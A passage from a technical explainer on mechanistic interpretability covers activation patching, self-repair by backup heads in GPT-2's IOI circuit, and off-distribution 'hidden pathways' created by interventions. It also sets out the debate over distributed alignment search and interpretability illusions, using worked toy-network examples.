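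The remedy makes the network's state more unnatural, since the Name Movers no longer write "Mary" but the backups keep the outputs they had when the Name Movers did. This is acceptable for a claim about which components produced the answer in the intact run, because the backups' fixed values come from that run. The remedy is safest when the fixed components feed only the final sum, where the calculation just subtracts one contribution and keeps the others. If more layers follow, they receive an inconsistent combination of outputs and may respond in ways they normally wouldn't.

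A test of what the model will do without a component has to let the backups respond rather than holding them fixed. For example, someone who plans to delete a head to stop a harmful behaviour needs to know whether backups will restore that behaviour.

The researcher also has to choose which components to hold fixed. Holding every later component fixed leaves only the direct effect, but many components work through others. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads influence the answer mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so holding the Name Movers fixed would make the S-Inhibition Heads look almost irrelevant.

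Even with the right components fixed, the test can't distinguish a backup from an eraser. McGrath and colleagues describe a simple eraser that always cancels its input, $B = -A$. If A is 2, the output is 0, and removing A leaves it at 0. Removing A while keeping B at −2 changes the output by 2, as in the backup example, even though A's contribution never reached the output in the intact run. The researcher should therefore report what B was doing in that run along with the result of fixing it.

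### Interaction effects

Compensation also explains much of the difference between the results of corrupting a component and restoring it. Suppose A and B both add nothing to the output on a corrupted prompt, which has no repeated name, and B compensates for A only when a name is repeated. Corrupting A in the clean run then changes the output by 0 because B compensates, but restoring A in the corrupted run changes it by 2.

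Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between these two numbers an interaction effect. If $Y$ is the output, $x$ the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one,

$$\mathrm{INT} = \underbrace{\big[Y(x) - Y(x \mid do(a = a(x')))\big]}_{\text{corrupting } a} - \underbrace{\big[Y(x' \mid do(a = a(x))) - Y(x')\big]}_{\text{restoring } a}$$

In the example it is −2. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the Name Movers, it was −2.281. Restoring this head raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, but corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Duplicate Token Heads showed the reverse. Restoring one alone did almost nothing, because its signal is useful only when other parts of the circuit are also working.

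Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound on the interaction for smooth networks:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_a\| \, \|\delta_{\text{rest}}\| \, C$$

Here $\delta_a$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $C$ is the largest curvature of the later computation between these states. If the later computation is linear between these states, the interaction is zero. When the researchers moved six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

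But shrinking the patch also shrinks the component's own effect, so it doesn't necessarily give a cleaner measurement. Making the two prompts more similar works better, because it shrinks $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ too. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the names, the rankings from corrupting and restoring correlated at 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. However, the more similar prompts would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26, because the name still repeats in both prompts.

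Any departure from simple addition of effects produces an interaction, so finding one doesn't prove a backup exists. Four of the documented backups behave much like Name Movers and have negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect with or without the Name Movers. Head 10.2 behaved more like a real backup, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the Name Movers were ablated. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Only ablating the groups together revealed these differences.

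The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. Ablating all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. A faithfulness score measures only the effect with the circuit intact.

### A normal mechanism or a reaction to damage

A backup may be part of the network's ordinary processing, or it may respond only because the ablation created an unnatural state. Rushing and Nanda warn that much self-repair could be a by-product of such states, as rescaling seems to be.

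They also have evidence on the other side. On general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. In IOI, the backups also began moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive. One possible explanation is that the stream holds a current guess and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an earlier head has already supplied the name, a later head has less error to correct. This can't be true of every component, since Rushing and Nanda's impression was that induction heads aren't repaired.

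In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report similar corrections in unaltered runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous one wrote. When they scaled a layer's output between zero and twice its usual size, the amount the next layer cancelled changed almost linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead. This looks like a normal mechanism that ablation reveals, but it can't account for the IOI backups because GPT-2 was one of the two families without it.

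Ahmad and colleagues make the broadest claim, that self-repair is a response already present before any ablation. They varied the one or two neurons that carry most of each model's true-or-false signal, using the dose scale on which 1 is the original activation and −1 is the activation on the paired statement. A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat and then jump, whereas a response that was already present should change steadily, even with small changes in dose.

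They fitted straight lines to later units' contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these moved against the signal. On IOI, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

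This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these units, but weaker evidence that ordinary processing uses the response. The doses kept the altered neurons between two natural values, but the rest of the state came from the original statement, so the combination may have been unnatural. A smooth reaction to that mismatch could also produce a straight line. The experiments also cover one main task, with units chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

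A more direct test would block only the connection from A to B on ordinary sentences. Suppose A naturally varies between 1.5 and 2. If $B = 2 - A$ in normal use, B cancels this variation and keeps the output at 2. Blocking the connection by giving B the average value of A, without changing A itself, would make the output vary between 1.75 and 2.25. If B instead responds only when A falls below 0.5, blocking the connection would change nothing on these sentences, even though B would still restore the answer after a full ablation. B would explain why the ablation had no effect, but it would not be part of how the model normally answers.

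## Measuring whether the altered state is unnatural and whether it matters

Ahmad and colleagues' experiment may have put the networks in unnatural states. Grant and colleagues divide this kind of concern into two questions, how far the altered states are from natural ones and whether the difference affects the conclusion. A researcher can measure the first, but the second is much harder to answer.

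### Why mixing natural states goes wrong

In their disc example, patching one coordinate between two natural states gave the point (1, 1), which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the disc's radius from the centre. A single patch can't produce a point farther out than that in a disc or a ball of any dimension, because the mixture's squared length is at most the sum of the squared lengths of the two states. Mixing more states can produce points much farther out. In a ball with 100 dimensions, taking each coordinate from a different natural state can give a point at 10 times the radius. When replacing many components, this is a reason to take all the replacement values from one source run.

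Grant and colleagues also prove that a region avoids the problem, meaning that patching never leaves it, if and only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Such a region is clearly safe. For the converse, suppose that patching never leaves the region, and choose for each coordinate a value that occurs in some natural state there. Start from a natural state with the chosen first value, then patch in each remaining value in turn from a natural state that has it. Every step stays inside the region, so the final state, which has all the chosen values, is natural too.

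If the region is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box aligned with the axes. Without convexity there are other exceptions, such as the four corners of a square.

A network breaks the condition whenever the value of one activation restricts the values another can take. The activations of the Duplicate Token Heads in GPT-2 small probably restrict each other this way, since the heads respond to the same repeated name. But the theorem guarantees only that some patch leaves the natural region, not that most do or that they land far outside it.

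### Measuring the distance

To see how far real interventions go, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on large language models.

- Mean-difference patching adds a fixed vector to an activation, namely the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They repeated an experiment by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
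- Sparse autoencoders can rebuild an activation from its features. They compared 2,000 rebuilt vectors from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones. They hadn't edited any features, so any divergence came from the rebuilding alone.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation $Q$ of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. They used 1,000 vectors from an existing DAS experiment on the Alpaca model.

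In symbols, DAS writes in

$$\hat h = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. Researchers train $Q$ so that the swap produces the output predicted by their hypothesis about what the network computes.

The main measure of divergence was earth mover's distance. If each set of states is a collection of piles of earth, this is the least average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one collection into the other:

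$$\mathrm{EMD}(H, \hat H) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - \hat h_j \rVert$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the earth that moves from natural state $h_i$ to altered state $\hat h_j$, and the minimum is over all ways of moving it that turn $H$ into $\hat H$.

The earth mover's distance can detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the altered states are (0, 1) and (1, 0). In both sets, each coordinate is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so checking the coordinates separately shows no difference. But every altered state is at distance 1 from the nearest natural one, and the earth mover's distance between the sets is 1.

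Two random samples of natural states will also be some distance apart, so Grant and colleagues subtract that baseline:

$$\text{divergence} = \mathrm{EMD}(H, \hat H) - \mathrm{EMD}(H, H')$$

where $H'$ is a second natural sample. All three methods produced divergence above the baseline. Mean-difference patching did so even though it changes activations along only one direction and usually produces the intended output. An intervention can therefore have a high success rate while creating states that the network doesn't normally produce.

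But earth mover's distance averages over all the states, so a few very strange ones may barely change it. Grant and colleagues also plotted the states along the two directions in which they varied most. For mean-difference patching, they plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest earth mover's distance of any layer, but they note that this distance didn't always match how separate the states looked in the plots. A later version of their paper adds seven other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states.

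Some evidence links larger distances to worse results. Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments (their term for the learned transformations used by DAS) on small networks that classify artificial states. They compared the distance in the directions DAS had found with how often an intervention produced the predicted output. Each extra 0.1 of distance went with a success rate about 3.4 percentage points lower, and distance explained 73% of the variation in success. But the errors around the fitted line were heavily skewed, so a few bad runs may have influenced the result. The training method also differed between runs, which could have affected both distance and success.

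### Changes that later computation ignores

A large distance may not matter at all. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and an intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

so nothing after this layer can respond to the change. The vectors that $W$ turns into zero make up its null space. In a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Grant and colleagues illustrated this with

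$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Adding $v$ to the state (3, 1) gives (4, 2), and $W$ maps both states to (2, 4). Adding a million times $v$ would also leave the output unchanged, even though the measured distance from the original state would be enormous.

Nonlinear layers can ignore changes too. A common nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so moving its input from −2 to −50 makes no difference. To cover such cases, Grant and colleagues define a behavioural null space for any later computation $\psi$ and any set of states $X$:

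$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}$$

An unnatural combination can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in an activation. Suppose activation $b$ affects the rest of the network only through its sign, and the natural states include $(a, b) = (10, 3)$ and $(2, 1)$. Patching $b$ from the second state into the first gives $(10, 1)$. If large values of $a$ always come with large values of $b$, this state never occurs naturally. But $b$ is still positive, so the network behaves as before. This kind of divergence is harmless to a researcher who wants to find out which activations matter and where their decision boundaries lie.

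### A patch that succeeds through a silent unit

Divergence becomes harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. They construct a small network in which a reader can check every step. It takes a state with four coordinates, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and passes it to three ReLU units, which receive

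$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1:}\quad & 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5 \\
\text{unit 2:}\quad & h_2 - 0.5 \\
\text{unit 3:}\quad & h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4
\end{aligned}
$$

The network's score is the sum of the three units' outputs. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. There are only four natural states, two for each class:

$$A_1 = [1, 0, 1, 0], \quad A_2 = [0, 1, 1, 0], \quad B_1 = [0, 0, 1, 0], \quad B_2 = [0, 0, 1, 1]$$

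For $A_1$, the first unit receives $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, the second receives −0.5 and the third receives $1 - 1 = 0$. After the ReLU, only the first is active, and the score is 0.25. The state $A_2$ activates only the second unit, with a score of 0.5. Neither class-B state activates any unit.

Now suppose that a researcher tries to turn class B into class A by mean-difference patching. The averages of the two classes are $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$ and $[0, 0, 1, 0.5]$, so the vector to add is

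$$\delta = [0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5]$$

Adding it to $B_1$ gives $[0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5]$. The units then receive

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1:}\quad & 0.375 + 0.125 - 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25 \\
\text{unit 2:}\quad & 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 \\
\text{unit 3:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding it to $B_2$ gives $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5]$, for which they receive

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1:}\quad & 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 - 0.5 = 0.25 \\
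\text{unit 2:}\quad & 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 \\
\text{unit 3:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

The table shows the outputs after the ReLU.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| $A_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| $B_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| $B_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| $B_1 + \delta$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
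| $B_2 + \delta$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch works both times, so someone who looked only at the class would count two successes. But $B_1 + \delta$ reaches class A entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. This can't be detected from the score, because $B_1 + \delta$ and $A_2$ both score 0.5.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating an unnatural circuit. That is true of $B_1 + \delta$ but not of $B_2 + \delta$, which uses unit 1, as $A_1$ does. The three units have identical outputs for $B_2 + \delta$ and $A_1$, so any later layer that takes its input from them will compute the same result for both.

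Even so, $B_2 + \delta$ doesn't activate unit 1 in the usual way. Its first two coordinates contribute 0.5, which only cancels the unit's bias of −0.5. The remaining 0.25 comes from the fourth coordinate, which is left over from $B_2$ and is zero in both natural class-A states. A researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude that half-strength values of the first two coordinates are enough to activate unit 1.

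Copying the first coordinate of $A_1$ into $B_1$ avoids the problem. The two states differ only in that coordinate, so the patch produces $A_1$ itself, which is a natural state. The hidden pathway became active because the researcher averaged two different ways of belonging to class A.

### An average of natural states may not behave like one

To check their diagnosis, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, the smallest convex region that contains all of the class's natural states. In this example, the hull is the line segment between $A_1$ and $A_2$. After the projection, unit 3 is silent and the state no longer counts as class A. They take this to confirm that the patch succeeded because of the divergence.

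But the nearest point on the segment to $B_1 + \delta$ is its midpoint, $[0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]$, the average of the two natural class-A states. For that average the units receive

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{unit 1:}\quad & 0.375 + 0.125 - 0.5 = 0 \\
\text{unit 2:}\quad & 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 \\
\text{unit 3:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The average of class A scores exactly 0, so the network assigns it to class B. Any patched state projected to this point therefore loses its class-A label, whatever route it used before. This includes $B_2 + \delta$, so the projection removes a success that used a normal unit and gave the later layers a normal input.

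When an effect disappears after projection, the hidden pathway may have caused the effect, or the projection may have moved the state to a point where the normal mechanism also fails. Researchers can guard against the second possibility by checking how the network processes the projected state before interpreting the disappearance. In this network, every other point on the segment has a positive score, so an average with slightly more or less weight on $A_1$ would still belong to class A.

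Mean ablation has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of $|a - 5|$.

### Misleading results without a silent unit

A patch can also mislead without activating anything that is normally silent. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network's decision depends on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On natural inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel, and the decision really depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The base run is at $[1, 1, 1, 1]$, which gives $y = 1$. The source run is at $[3, 3, -1, -1]$, which gives $y = -1$. Patching only $h_2$ gives $[1, 3, 1, 1]$ and

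$$y = 1 - 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$$

The patched value of $y$ equals the source run's, so $h_2$ appears to carry the decision. Checking the coordinates individually or the later layers wouldn't reveal the problem, because each coordinate's value and the $y$ that later layers receive both occur naturally. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would reveal it, because they cancel again and $y$ stays at 1.

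Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, although it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions. Partial cancellation is more plausible, because Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in several model families partly cancel what the previous layer wrote.

### Changes that stay invisible until the context shifts

An intervention may also have an effect that doesn't appear in the researcher's tests. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and demonstrate it by adding a layer to the ReLU network. The new layer gives each of the three classes A, B and C its own score, and the highest score wins. It also receives a number $c$ from elsewhere in the network, which represents the context. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the outputs of the three units, the class scores are

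$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

and a tie goes to the earlier letter. For $B_1 + \delta$, only $u_3$ is active, at 0.5. Classes A and B therefore tie at 0.25, and class C scores $c - 0.5$. The network answers A as long as $c$ is no more than 0.75, and C above that.

No natural state behaves this way. For $A_1$, classes A and B also tie at 0.25, but class C scores only $c - 1$, so it doesn't win until $c$ is above 1.25. The two class-B states also switch to C at 1.25, and $A_2$ switches at 1.5. If the researcher ran every test with $c$ below 0.75, the patch would seem to work perfectly, but it would give the wrong class whenever $c$ was between 0.75 and 1.25. Grant and colleagues mention this problem only for $c$ up to 1. By contrast, $B_2 + \delta$ gives the same answers as $A_1$ in every context, because it produces the same unit outputs.

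They define dormant changes with the behavioural null space. If $\mathcal{C}_1$ is the set of contexts that a researcher has tested and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all contexts, the dormant changes are

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C}_1) \setminus \mathcal{N}(\psi, X, \mathcal{C})$$

These are changes that make no difference in any tested context but do in some other one. Ruling them out would require testing every context, which is infeasible for a language model. In the IOI experiment, for example, a patch at the second "John" could leave the preference for "Mary" unchanged but affect how the model continues the story two sentences later. The logit difference at the end of the first sentence would not show this later effect.

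### Turning the theory into a test

Grant and colleagues suggest an approximate test for researchers who count a change as harmless only if it is in the behavioural null space.

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the altered state.
2. Fit a flat surface through them, using the directions in which they vary most, and project the altered state onto it.
3. Subtract the projected state from the altered one. The remainder is the divergence vector $v$.
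4. Add $v$ to many natural states $x$, and call the divergence harmless if $\psi(x + v)$ never differs from $\psi(x)$ by more than a chosen tolerance.

In the original ReLU example, the result of this test depends heavily on what $\psi$ measures. The surface is the line through $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the divergence vectors for $B_1 + \delta$ and $B_2 + \delta$ are $[0, 0, 0, -0.5]$ and $[0, 0, 0, 0.5]$. Adding each vector to the four natural states gives these results.

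| Output compared | Divergence of $B_1 + \delta$ | Divergence of $B_2 + \delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Changes by up to 0.5 | Changes by up to 0.25 |
| Class | Never changes | $B_2$ changes to class A |

With a tolerance of zero, both divergences count as harmful if the test compares scores. If it compares classes, only the other divergence counts as harmful, and the divergence of $B_1 + \delta$ counts as harmless even though this is the state that relies on the silent unit. It counts as harmless because the test adds the divergence vector to natural states rather than to the state where the researcher used it. The vector activates unit 3 on $A_1$ and $A_2$, but those states already belong to class A, and it doesn't activate the unit on $B_1$ or $B_2$.

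A test that also compared the outputs of the three units would detect the silent one. Grant and colleagues warn that their procedure isn't guaranteed to work, especially for dormant changes.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, uses a simpler rule. The library measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural one, allowing for how much natural activations vary in each direction. If this distance is above 2, the library labels the patch harmful when its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs, and harmless when the effect is smaller. Both successful patches in the ReLU example would count as harmful if they exceeded the distance threshold, since the rule doesn't check which unit produced the effect. A dormant change would count as harmless because it has no effect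 yet.

The distance threshold is also too low for long vectors. If natural activations follow a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, they typically lie about 8 from the average on this measure, so the rule would flag nearly all of them. A better threshold would be based on the distances of held-out natural states.

### Why harm depends on the claim

In their talk, Grant and colleagues contrast two claims a researcher might make from the same experiment: that they found "a" computational pathway that does something, or that they found "the" pathway that does it. The result for $B_1 + \delta$ supports only the first claim, because unit 3 can produce a class-A answer but the network never uses that unit on natural states. For someone who only wants to steer the network towards class A, the hidden pathway is acceptable until the context changes the answer to C.

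A change in the null space can also be harmful to some claims. When the state (3, 1) became (4, 2) in the matrix example, the output stayed the same, but the first coordinate's contribution to the first output rose from 3 to 4 and the second's changed from −1 to −2. The change therefore doesn't affect a measurement of the layer's overall output, but it gives the wrong numbers for how much each coordinate normally contributes. A researcher testing whether a direction is in the null space has to move the state along it, even if the resulting state is unnatural.

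Grant and colleagues therefore argue that any complete list of harmless divergences would favour some scientific claims over others. In the ReLU example, $B_2 + \delta$ is harmless to a claim about what happens after unit 1, but not to a claim about what normally activates that unit.

They also acknowledge that they have no reliable way to identify harmful divergence in a real network. They consider any divergence outside the null space potentially harmful, although they think a large enough set of test cases will be enough for many practical projects. They propose a training loss that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, but it also reduces harmless divergence. A later paper, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describes experiments that plant hidden pathways in language models to test a detector against a known answer.

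## Comparing a learned direction with a patch of the whole state

In the ReLU network, the researcher activated a hidden pathway by accident. Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes this more likely because it searches for the direction that, when patched, best produces a chosen output.

### How DAS finds a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS because a network may spread one variable over several neurons. They illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true (1) or not (0). Its two hidden neurons are

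$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the state (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer "false". The inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ stores the first input, and so copies the value of $h_1$ from the second run into the first. The state becomes (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false" even though both inputs should now count as true. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28) and the right answer, because the first input corresponds to a direction that involves both neurons.

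For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch is

$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v$$

This replaces the base state's value along $v$ with the source's and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. It is the earlier rotation formula with one coordinate swapped.

To train $v$, a researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement. For IOI, one variable in the algorithm could be whether the repeated name comes first. The algorithm predicts the output if that variable took its value from the source prompt. The researcher then patches many pairs of prompts and uses gradient descent to adjust $v$, but not the network's weights, so that the predicted output becomes more probable. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the predicted output's probability. The standard score, interchange intervention accuracy,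 is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted output.

This loss depends only on the output of the patched run, so it doesn't favour states that the network produces on its own. To test how much this allows DAS to do, Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at their task. DAS couldn't raise the score when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. But it also means that, given enough spare dimensions, training DAS can produce some control over an output that the network never learned to compute.

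### Combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a successful direction can mislead. Their example is a linear network with three hidden neurons that copies its input to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we can patch along different directions.

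| Direction | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two neurons alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their combined direction changes it as much as patching the neuron that actually carries the signal. The two states differ by 4 in the first neuron. Patching along the combined direction changes the second neuron by half that difference, from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output.

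Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads send a signal that reduces the Name Movers' attention to either the first or the second name. The researchers trained DAS directions to carry this signal, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). They trained one direction in the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8 (counting from zero) and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP.

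The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference on new names and sentence templates. At 100%, the average preference for the right name is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
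| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions removed most of the effect. Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted dimensions as disconnected if they don't affect where the Name Movers attend. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction there made little difference.

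They expect such directions in almost any MLP that sits between two communicating components, whether or not it takes part in the task. The residual stream carries the signal past the MLP, and the MLP's neurons will usually vary with it. Some combination of neurons will also write in the direction that the later component reads. To test this, they trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did.

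### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and argues that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations. All five people who wrote the DAS paper signed the reply.

They apply the test to $h_3$, the neuron that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-neuron network. Only the combination $2h_2 + h_3$ affects the output, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion too.

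The result depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the loss even larger. It actually restores the full effect. But the same is true of the misleading direction:

| Direction | Output | Without disconnected part | The same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
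| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, and the good direction fails by more. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network, although their footnote is wrong. The test has more information for separating directions in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions affect the output, compared with one in this network.

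They argue more generally that a real representation will usually have a disconnected part, because inputs make a network's states vary over some region and there is no reason for this variation to exclude the directions that later layers ignore. This seems correct, so having such a part isn't a defect in itself. They also say that interchange interventions stay within the region of natural states by construction, which is false here. Every natural state has the form $(x, 0, x)$, and neither $(1, 0, 5)$ nor $(3, 2, 1)$ does.

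Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from language models. GPT-2 small solves the task about 92% of the time, so they interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. They think the percentage fall in logit difference can mislead, because moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several heads share this signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer. The near-tie in the probability example is also unrepresentative, since the average logit difference in their data was about 3.3.

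The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this makes overfitting more likely, and that it tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", which shows little about how the model finds that answer.

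Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but would regard a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that they have no definition of a true explanation. They call the distinction between the misleading direction and $h_3$ in the three-neuron network artificial, because after the hidden layer is rotated, the misleading direction has the role that $h_3$ had before. They still think cancelling signals are the less likely explanation for GPT-2, because the effect persists with random weights and it would be surprising if every MLP along the way were involved.

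Atticus Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, then became a co-author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset. It recommends running DAS on the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two sides still disagree about whether a direction that works only through a normally dormant route counts as a discovery about the network. It does show that the direction can control the network's behavior, but the −8% from patching the entire MLP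 is a strong reason not to claim that the network naturally uses it.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Oddly, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while replacing the entire state that contains the direction lowered it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen.

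Let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ be the change in the state, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit of movement in each direction. To first order (ignoring curvature), the effect of patching the whole state is $w^\top \Delta$, and the effect of patching along a unit direction $d$ is

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular unit directions that span the space, then $\Delta$ is the sum of its components along them, so

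$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(d_j) = w^\top \sum_{j=1}^{n} (d_j^\top \Delta)\, d_j = w^\top \Delta$$

Because the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

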